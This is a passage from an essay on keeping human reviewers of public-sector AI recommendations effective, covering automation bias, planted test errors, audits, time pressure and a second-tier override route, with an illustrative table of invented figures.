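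Being watched can also make people too quick to reject AI recommendations. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with heightened concern about their image rejected AI recommendations and relied on their own worse judgements. A manager who praises staff for independence may increase the number of overrides without improving their quality.

### Planted errors and audits of acceptances

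Planting known errors among real recommendations can both test reviewers and keep them alert. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system failures during training became better at recognising them later.

A reviewer's early experience with a tool seems to matter a lot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. An agency could instead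 include obvious errors by the tool in the cases a new reviewer sees in her first week, before she learns to expect the tool to be right.

Warning reviewers about AI error takes even less effort than planting errors for them to find. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people acquired from a faulty AI, although the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. None of these studies shows that planted errors improve decisions in a benefits office or a court. Planted cases also take staff time, and reviewers who learn they missed one may start rejecting correct results as well as wrong ones.

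Auditors look for real mistakes among the recommendations that reviewers accepted. Austria planned to track counsellors who routinely agreed with its tool, which suggests that such checks are practical, but the plan is not evidence that they make reviewers more careful.

A small audit can easily miss reviewers' errors. If 2 percent of accepted recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors more than a third of the time. With a sample of 150, that chance is below 5 percent. The auditor should also read the file before seeing the recommendation, or she may repeat the reviewer's mistake.

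The audit should also cover some overrides. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rate.

### Time to check

More time gives reviewers a chance to check, but the experimental evidence on its effect is not clear-cut. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI. Bad advice turned a correct estimate into a wrong one about 7 percent of the time. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it seemed to make the experts rely more on the bad advice when they made one.

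These experts could see everything they needed on the slide. A call screener under time pressure may never open the county's records, so a shortage of time could harm her decisions far more than theirs. An agency could test this by giving some teams smaller caseloads and having someone else check their decisions. It would have to pay for the experiment, because if a proper review takes 15 minutes instead of five, the same staff can handle only a third as many cases.

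Reviewers may catch more errors when a score is quicker to check. According to AI Watchdog, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A long account of how a model works is unlikely to save a busy caseworker effort. A short list of the facts the model used, which Allegheny's screeners never had, might. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence level helped them judge when to rely on it, while written explanations made little difference.

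### Who should have the power to override?

About 10 percent of the mid-Atlantic bail judges outperformed their tool, so an agency might want to give override rights only to people who use them well. Years of service did not identify the best bail judges, although more experienced people were misled less in two other studies. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, a very large fall but much smaller than the one among beginners. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) similarly found that tutors were less likely than members of the public to follow wrong AI suggestions about teaching. Neither study shows that years of service would identify the best reviewers in a public agency.

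A second tier avoids having to choose among front-line staff. Anyone can refer a doubtful result with a click, and a small group then decides, much as in Australia's planned review route. Take the earlier example of a tool that is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, with reviewers who reject 60 percent of its wrong results and 20 percent of its right ones. Suppose they refer those cases instead of overriding them, and the second tier changes 80 percent of the wrong results it receives and 10 percent of the right ones:

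| Procedure | Errors corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Front-line staff override | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Front-line staff refer, second tier decides | 4.8 | 1.8 | 7 |

First-tier reviewers don't have to be especially accurate, because a mistaken referral takes some time but doesn't change the outcome. But if the second tier changed more than about 27 percent of the correct results it received, the agency would make fewer errors by banning overrides altogether.

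These numbers are invented, and the arrangement would have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. The second tier would have to read 24 of every 100 cases, and its members would be judging people they hadn't met, as in Australia. They would also need to form their own view before seeing the score, or they could defer to it as the front-line staff might have.
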